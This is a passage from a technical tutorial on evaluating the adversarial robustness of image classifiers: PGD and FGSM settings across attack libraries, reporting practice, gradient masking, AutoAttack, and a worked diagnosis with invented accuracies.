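    a, b = x[:, 0] - 0.5, x[:, 1] - 0.5
    m = -3 + 40*a + 40*b - 400*b**2
    return torch.stack([torch.zeros_like(m), m], dim=1)

x = torch.tensor([[0.5, 0.5]])
target = torch.tensor([1])
print(attack_until(two_pixels, x, target, 0.1, 0.02, 10, tau=0.5))
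```

The result should match the earlier table of stopping steps, with an image at (0.56, 0.56), a confidence of 0.589 and a stop at step 3. With τ = 0.9, `stop_step` should stay at −1.

An untargeted version of the loop needs fixed labels. If the user leaves out `y`, the one-step function uses the model's prediction for the current image as the label, and that prediction changes as soon as the attack succeeds. In the two-pixel run, the label changes at step 3. If the run continues, step 4 attacks the new label and moves the image to $a = 0.04$, $b = 0.08$, where the confidence in the wrong class falls back to 0.319. The full PGD function avoids this by choosing the label once, before the first step.

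### The moving ε-ball

It is tempting to skip the one-step function and call PGD repeatedly with `nb_iter=1`, checking the confidence between calls:

```python
# Wrong: the limit now applies to each call, not to the whole attack
for n in range(20):
    x_adv = projected_gradient_descent(
        model, x_adv, eps=8/255, eps_iter=2/255, nb_iter=1,
        norm=np.inf, clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0,
        y=target, targeted=True,
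    )
```

PGD treats whatever image it receives as the original, so each call centres a new ε-ball on the latest image and nothing limits the total distance from the first one. Even with random starts switched off, twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 40/255, five times the intended limit.

In the two-pixel run, no image within ε = 0.1 has a target confidence above 0.881. With repeated calls and no random starts, the first pixel passes its limit at the sixth call and the confidence reaches 0.940. After ten calls, the confidence is 0.997 and the first pixel has changed by 0.2. An experimenter who uses τ = 0.9 would therefore record a success even though the image is outside the ε limit set by the threat model.

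Random starts, which are on by default, make the problem worse. Each call adds noise of up to 8/255 before taking its step of 2/255, so the noise is on average twice as large as the step. Over twenty calls, the accumulated noise in a pixel reaches a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels if the pixel's value stays away from 0 and 255. The attack may still fool the classifier, but much of the change to the image is unrelated to the gradient.

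Switching off random starts and clipping around the first image after every call makes this loop correct and equivalent to the one above. Running PGD from the original image with one step, then two, then three, again without random starts, also works. It follows the same path but repeats earlier steps, so checking all twenty takes 210 steps in total. With any of these methods, the largest difference between the final and original images should not exceed ε by more than rounding error.

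### Defaults and stopping in other libraries

Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and torchattacks are common alternatives to CleverHans. Foolbox began as a library that searches for the smallest successful change. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) presents version 3, a rewrite, as a fast library for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a large library that IBM started, and torchattacks is a small one for PyTorch. The table gives the defaults for their L∞ attacks. Its last column gives the total distance Nα as a multiple of ε, and this multiple must be at least 2 for a run to cross the ball.

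| Library | ε | Step size | Steps | Random start | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 3.1.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | On | 1.7 ε |
| Foolbox 2, BIM | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | Off | 1.7 ε |
| Foolbox 3, PGD | Required | ε/30 | 40 | On | 1.3 ε |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | Off | 33 ε |
| Torchattacks, PGD | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | On | 2.5 ε |

"PGD with default settings" can thus mean very different attacks. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox it is IFGSM, because the run starts at the original image unless the user asks for random starts. The step size is also large, a third of ε, so many of the hundred steps may just move back and forth. The Torchattacks defaults are for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and their step size matches the 2.5ε/N rule exactly, but ten steps are still few for attacking a robust model.

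Of these, only Foolbox 2 has a built-in stop at a target confidence. The user chooses the criterion for success, which can be a minimum probability for a target class. By default, `return_early` is on and a run ends at the first image that meets the criterion. Foolbox 2 also searches over ε by default, using the given value only as a starting point, so a fixed limit requires turning off `binary_search`.

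Foolbox 3 no longer offers this. Its PGD accepts a criterion for any wrong label or for a target class, but not for a minimum probability, and it always takes the full number of steps. According to the release notes on PyUp, the developers rewrote all the attacks to process whole batches. That may be why they dropped the early stop, since the images in a batch would reach the target at different steps. PGD in torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also runs for a fixed number of steps. To stop at a target confidence, users of any of these libraries need a loop like the one above.

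### What to report

According to the CleverHans README, authors should use a numbered release and report the version, the attack and every setting that affects it. To compare a result with one from an earlier paper, they should use the version used in that paper.

The version matters because bug fixes can change results. Release notes on Safety CLI list a fix to PGD's `eps` argument in a release between 3.0.0 and 4.0.0. The project's numbering rule requires a new major version when a fix changes benchmark results, so that authors can safely compare results from versions with the same first digit. If the `eps` bug affected any published results, that release broke the rule, and citing "CleverHans 3" would not be precise enough. Anyone who installs the code directly from GitHub gets changes made after 4.0.0, so they should also report the commit identifier.

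The README's sample sentence gives the version, the attack, the norm, ε and the resulting accuracy. That is nearly enough for FGSM, although the pixel scale is missing. For IFGSM or PGD, a reader needs more to repeat the test:

- the versions of the attack library and of PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow;
- the model, the test images and any preprocessing, including where normalization takes place;
- the norm, ε, the pixel scale and the clipping bounds;
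- the step size, the number of steps, the kind of start and the number of runs;
- whether the attack used true labels, predicted labels or target classes, and how the experimenter chose the targets;
- the stopping rule, with τ or κ if there is one, and how many images never reached it;
- the largest change measured in the final images.

Two sentences can report most of this information for the CIFAR-10 call above: "We attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, using PGD from CleverHans 4.0.0 on PyTorch (L∞, ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, 20 steps, one random start, true labels, no early stopping). The largest change to any pixel value was 0.0314."

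## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

PGD can show that a classifier fails on an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on it. A 20-step run visits only 20 points in a huge ε-ball, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on a model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they exist, but note that each one covers only specific images and that most proof methods need a network designed for them. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), these methods cannot yet guarantee as much robustness as adversarial training appears to achieve. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds, and some have been far too high.

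### How gradients become useless

An attack can fail because of its settings, such as too few steps. It can also fail because of gradient masking, where adversarial images exist but the model's gradients don't help the attacker find them.

An attack can fail because the defence includes a processing step without a useful derivative. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the first layer. Values of 0.51 and 0.54 then give the same logits, so the gradient is zero, yet moving from 0.54 to 0.56 could change the label. JPEG compression causes the same problem. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and treat it as if it changed nothing in the backward pass, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

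Randomness in the defence can also make an attack fail. If a defence randomly rotates or shifts each picture, a step that helps the attack under one rotation may hurt it under the next. The attacker can average the loss over many random draws and follow the gradient of that average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over nearby images also helps against deterministic networks whose loss rises and falls sharply between neighbouring images.

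Training can mask gradients too. The network trained on FGSM images, described earlier, resisted FGSM but not PGD, because the gradient at the original image was no longer a reliable way to find changes that would fool the network.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

Rounding alone can make an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss fail against a very confident classifier. For an untargeted attack, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the confidence minus 1 for the true class and the confidence for every other class. The table gives the results for the two-pixel classifier at the original image, in 32-bit arithmetic, as its logits grow.

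| Logits multiplied by | True logit's lead | True-class confidence | Wrong-class confidence | Derivatives for the two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | −0.047 and 0.047 |
| 7 | 21 | 1 | 0.0000000008 | 0 and 0.0000000008 |
| 100 | 300 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so in the second row the true-class confidence rounds to 1 and its derivative becomes zero. The wrong class still has a tiny derivative. In the last row its confidence is about $10^{-130}$, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, so the whole gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so IFGSM never changes the original image. But multiplying the logits by 100 changes no label, so the classifier is no more robust than before and still misclassifies the image at $a = b = 0.06$.

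A margin loss avoids the problem by skipping the softmax. The attacker increases the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, which is $m$ in this example. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises both slopes of $m$ at the original image from 40 to 4,000 but doesn't change their signs, so the label still changes at step 3.

A targeted cross-entropy attack would also work here if the program computes the loss directly from the logits, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the target logit is −1 when the target confidence is zero.

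Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) also corrects for the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the logits are 200, 100 and 0. The attacker tries to increase the DLR, and the classifier mislabels the picture once the DLR is positive. The loss needs at least three classes, and it can fail when the top three logits are almost equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

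### Five tests of the attack

The following tests are listed roughly in order of effort. Most come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn that an ineffective defence can pass every item on it.

1. Compare PGD with FGSM. If FGSM fools more pictures, PGD's steps may be too short, as in the network-traffic experiment described earlier, or its later gradients may be misleading. Trying other step sizes usually separates the two.
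2. Raise ε until the attack must succeed. An L∞ limit of 0.5 allows a uniformly grey picture, so accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing. At 1, the attacker can replace the whole picture, and accuracy should reach zero. If it stays high, the attack is broken, whatever the cause.
3. Double the number of steps. If accuracy keeps falling, the run was too short and the last figure is still too high. If it stops falling, the attack may have converged or may be stuck.
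4. Try attacks that don't use the model's gradients. These have less information than PGD and should do worse. If they do better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.
5. Try random noise of the same size, with at least 10,000 draws per picture. If noise fools as many pictures as PGD does, the gradients are giving the attacker no useful direction.

For the fourth test, the experimenter can make adversarial images on another network and transfer them. The other network should resemble the defended one as closely as possible and misclassify the images with high confidence. Gradient-free attacks query the defended model itself. ZOO, for example, estimates derivatives by measuring how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Boundary Attack needs only the labels but makes many more queries. Current gradient-free attacks do badly against randomized models, so their failure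 against such a model is weak evidence of robustness.

Attacks are best compared picture by picture, because two attacks can each leave 50% accuracy but succeed on different pictures, which puts the robust accuracy below 50%. Running both IFGSM and PGD adds little because they are nearly the same attack. Testing only with the attack used in training is not enough either, since the network may have overfitted to it.

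The wide CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues passes the tests for which they give figures. Its accuracy is 56.1% under FGSM, well above its 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Its accuracy is 64.2% on PGD images made on an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those made on an ordinarily trained copy. Both transferred attacks are much weaker than direct PGD, as they should be.

### Warnings that the program can record

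Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six measurements that a program can make automatically.

| What the program finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty step in the backward pass, or use the logits |
| The loss changes by 10% or more on average across 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many points |
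| The last image gets the true label, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Keep the best image |
| The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the improvement in the best loss | Change the step size or take more steps |
| The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack fails even without a limit on ε | Change the loss |

Third, Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in CleverHans, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image of a run, even if an earlier one had succeeded. When they re-tested one defence, they found that this had hidden successful attacks on 33% of the images. Stopping the loop at the first wrong label avoids the error.

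The sixth warning is harder to interpret. They ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six networks that other researchers had published as robust, using ten pictures for each. It failed on two to five pictures for five of the networks and on all ten for the other. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but it may get stuck far from the original picture and still search well within 8/255. The warning is a good reason to try another loss, but only a successful attack within 8/255 would show that a published accuracy is too high.

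### AutoAttack and re-tests of published defences

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which tries several wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label
- Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the picture without using gradients

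Square Attack is included mainly to expose gradient masking. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if the model's accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the three gradient-based attacks.

AutoAttack often changes the result only a little on adversarially trained networks. In Reznik and colleagues' test, it gave accuracies 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower than PGD did. The difference can be very large on defences with masked gradients. Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. They used 100 test pictures for each defence and ran Auto-PGD with each loss, but not the other two parts of AutoAttack. The last column gives the accuracy after they repaired the original attack.

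| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (jagged loss) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
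| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Auto-PGD fails almost completely against the distilled model, whose outputs are saturated, when it uses the cross-entropy loss, but it succeeds on every image with the DLR loss. The ensemble's developers had tested it with only 10 steps of PGD. It had no special protection, and 100 steps broke it.

The last two rows show that DLR is not always the better loss. Deep neural rejection adds an extra class for suspicious images, and the class scores tend to be almost equal. The DLR denominator then becomes tiny and the loss saturates. Using both losses protects against the failure of either one.

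Even Auto-PGD can make a model look much more robust than it is. Against k-winners-take-all, its better version leaves 28% accuracy, while an attack that averages the loss over 2,000 nearby points leaves 9%. Against JPEG compression, Auto-PGD had to attack the network without the compression and transfer the resulting images, which left accuracy at 51% or higher. An attack that approximated the compression in its backward pass and aimed for high confidence in the wrong label lowered accuracy to 1%. With only 100 images, differences of a few points could be chance, but these gaps are much too large for that.

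Not every network looked weak under the same method. An adversarially trained network kept 48% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and none of the six warnings appeared.

### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers looked for possible weaknesses in the paper and source code, then ran experiments to test their guesses. In most cases, they then wrote a loss that gradient descent could follow, chose a way to minimise it, and repeated both steps as they learned from failed attempts. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen defences were less robust than reported, even though they came after the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

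The thirteen defences are not a random sample, so they don't show how common the mistake is. The researchers acknowledge that some of the underlying techniques may improve robustness when used differently.

A more recent example is the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence of Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Its gradients form patterns that make sense to people, which could suggest that the network uses the same features people do. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) confirms these patterns but finds only very small robustness. It also mentions ME-Net, an older defence with interpretable gradients and only very moderate robustness. A gradient that looks meaningful is therefore poor evidence that an attack would have found any adversarial images that existed.

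Re-testing defences takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that, in one analysis of defences from a 2018 conference, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Developers who publish their code and trained weights spare others most of that work.

### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026). The network guesses a label, sometimes at random, and gets a reward if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, their six-layer network kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of L2 PGD with ε = 7, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. They attribute the higher accuracy to small gradients whose direction changes from step to step.

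The limit of 7 is fourteen times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, so such high accuracy is suspicious, and Zou and colleagues' own transfer test confirms the suspicion. PGD images made on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, while images made on the reinforcement-trained network itself cut it only to 48.84%. This is gradient masking by the fourth test above. Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial images still exist and that the training only makes them harder to find.

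Their L∞ results show the size of the error even without a second network. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an L2 attack with ε = 2 can reach every image that the L∞ attack can. The L2 attack should therefore do at least as well if both searches are thorough. The table compares the reinforcement-trained network's accuracies under the two attacks.

| L∞ limit | Accuracy, L∞ PGD | Larger L2 limit | Accuracy, L2 PGD |
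|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71.88% | 0.5 | 71.17% |
| 4/255 | 49.28% | 1 | 70.11% |
| 8/255 | 15.76% | 2 | 69.05% |
| 16/255 | 4.18% | 3.5 | 65.52% |

At ε = 3.5, true L2 robust accuracy is at most 4.18%, but L2 PGD gives an estimate of 65.52%. It missed adversarial images for more than 60% of the pictures, even though it took 250 steps and the L∞ attack took 100.

The L2 attack also failed on some images with the ordinary network. It left 14.26% at ε = 3.5, while L∞ PGD left 0.29% in the smaller set, so part of the problem may lie in the attack's settings or code. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08% even at ε = 7, which Zou and colleagues attribute to its smoother representations. Saturated softmax outputs could also explain this result, and a run with a margin loss would test that.

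The unstable gradients aren't evidence of robustness either. Durgule found that adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar gradient alignment from step to step. In the reinforcement learning experiments, successive gradients often pointed in partly opposite directions. In the two-pixel example, the slope in $b$ also reverses between steps when the steps are too long.

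Zou and colleagues recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, and this has better support. Under all four parts of AutoAttack, the combination kept 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. However, it too shows signs of masking, since its accuracy was 46.91% under direct PGD but 22.56% on attack images transferred from the network with adversarial training alone. The gain over adversarial training was only about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the combined network was less accurate on unaltered pictures.

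They did not design an attack for their own networks, which they list as a limitation, so the experiments don't rule out masking. The experiments show that masking occurs with reinforcement learning alone, but they don't show how much of the combination's gain would survive an adaptive attack.

### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

If Mądry and colleagues are right that no attack using only gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD, a network that resists PGD should resist every such attack. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with limited computing power. They also expect attackers without access to the network, who must rely on transferred images, to do even worse.

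The conjecture has held up well for the kind of network it was based on. Stronger attacks since 2017 have lowered the measured robust accuracy of their wide CIFAR-10 network by less than two percentage points. Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD versions also found differences of only a few points.

The claim does not hold for all classifiers unless the attacker may also choose the loss. Auto-PGD uses only gradients, and it fooled the distilled network on every picture with the DLR loss but on almost none with cross-entropy. Results on the reinforcement-trained network contradict the expectation about transferred images. PGD also greatly overestimated the L2 robustness of their own MNIST network.

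The 100,000 restarts behind the conjecture could not have revealed this, because they all used the same loss. If that loss is flat around a picture, the runs can all end at similar values because they have all failed. PGD is a good stand-in for other gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks under the norm used in training. For a new kind of defence, the experimenter has to show that the gradients work before relying on PGD.

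### A worked diagnosis

The accuracies below are invented. They describe a CIFAR-10 classifier whose developers claim 62% robust accuracy at 8/255, measured on 1,000 test pictures. All gradient attacks start at the original picture and, except in line 9, use the cross-entropy loss. The iterated ones use steps of 2.5ε/N.

| Line | Attack | ε | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 91.0% |
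| 2 | Random noise, 10,000 draws per picture | 8/255 | 89.5% |
| 3 | FGSM | 8/255 | 66.0% |
| 4 | IFGSM, 20 steps | 8/255 | 62.0% |
| 5 | IFGSM, 200 steps | 8/255 | 61.7% |
| 6 | IFGSM, 200 steps | 128/255 | 60.4% |
| 7 | Images made on an ordinary network | 8/255 | 41.0% |
| 8 | Square Attack | 8/255 | 33.0% |
| 9 | IFGSM, 200 steps, margin loss | 8/255 | 4.0% |
| 10 | All the attacks at 8/255, worst result per picture | 8/255 | 3.2% |

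Lines 1 to 5 look reassuring. Noise does little, so the gradients must be useful on at least some pictures. IFGSM beats FGSM, and taking ten times as many steps succeeds on only three more pictures. An experimenter who stopped here would probably accept the developers' 62%.

Line 6 shows that something is wrong. At ε = 128/255, the attack could turn every picture the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy is at most about 10%. Accuracy under the attack is 60.4%, so it must be missing adversarial images for about half of the pictures. Since accuracy hardly depends on ε, the attack may be leaving many pictures unchanged.

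Line 7 shows that adversarial images exist within the original limit, and it lowers the upper bound from 61.7% to 41.0%. Line 8 lowers it further, to 33.0%, with an attack that uses less information than IFGSM. These results suggest gradient masking but don't identify its cause.

Accuracy falls from 61.7% on line 5 to 4.0% on line 9. Only the loss differs between the two lines, so the cross-entropy loss was saturating. The experimenter can confirm this by counting the images that were still classified correctly after the line 5 attack and had a gradient of exactly zero. If accuracy on line 9 had stayed near 60%, the next causes to check would have been a processing step without a derivative or randomness in the classifier.

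Line 10 counts a picture as robust only if it survived every attack at 8/255. The other attacks fooled eight pictures that the margin-loss attack did not, leaving 32 of the 1,000 counted as robust. The experimenter should report 3.2% as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

If line 6 had fallen to nearly zero and lines 7 to 9 had all stayed above 61.7%, the developers' figure would have been plausible. The next step would then have been to run AutoAttack and an attack designed for the classifier.
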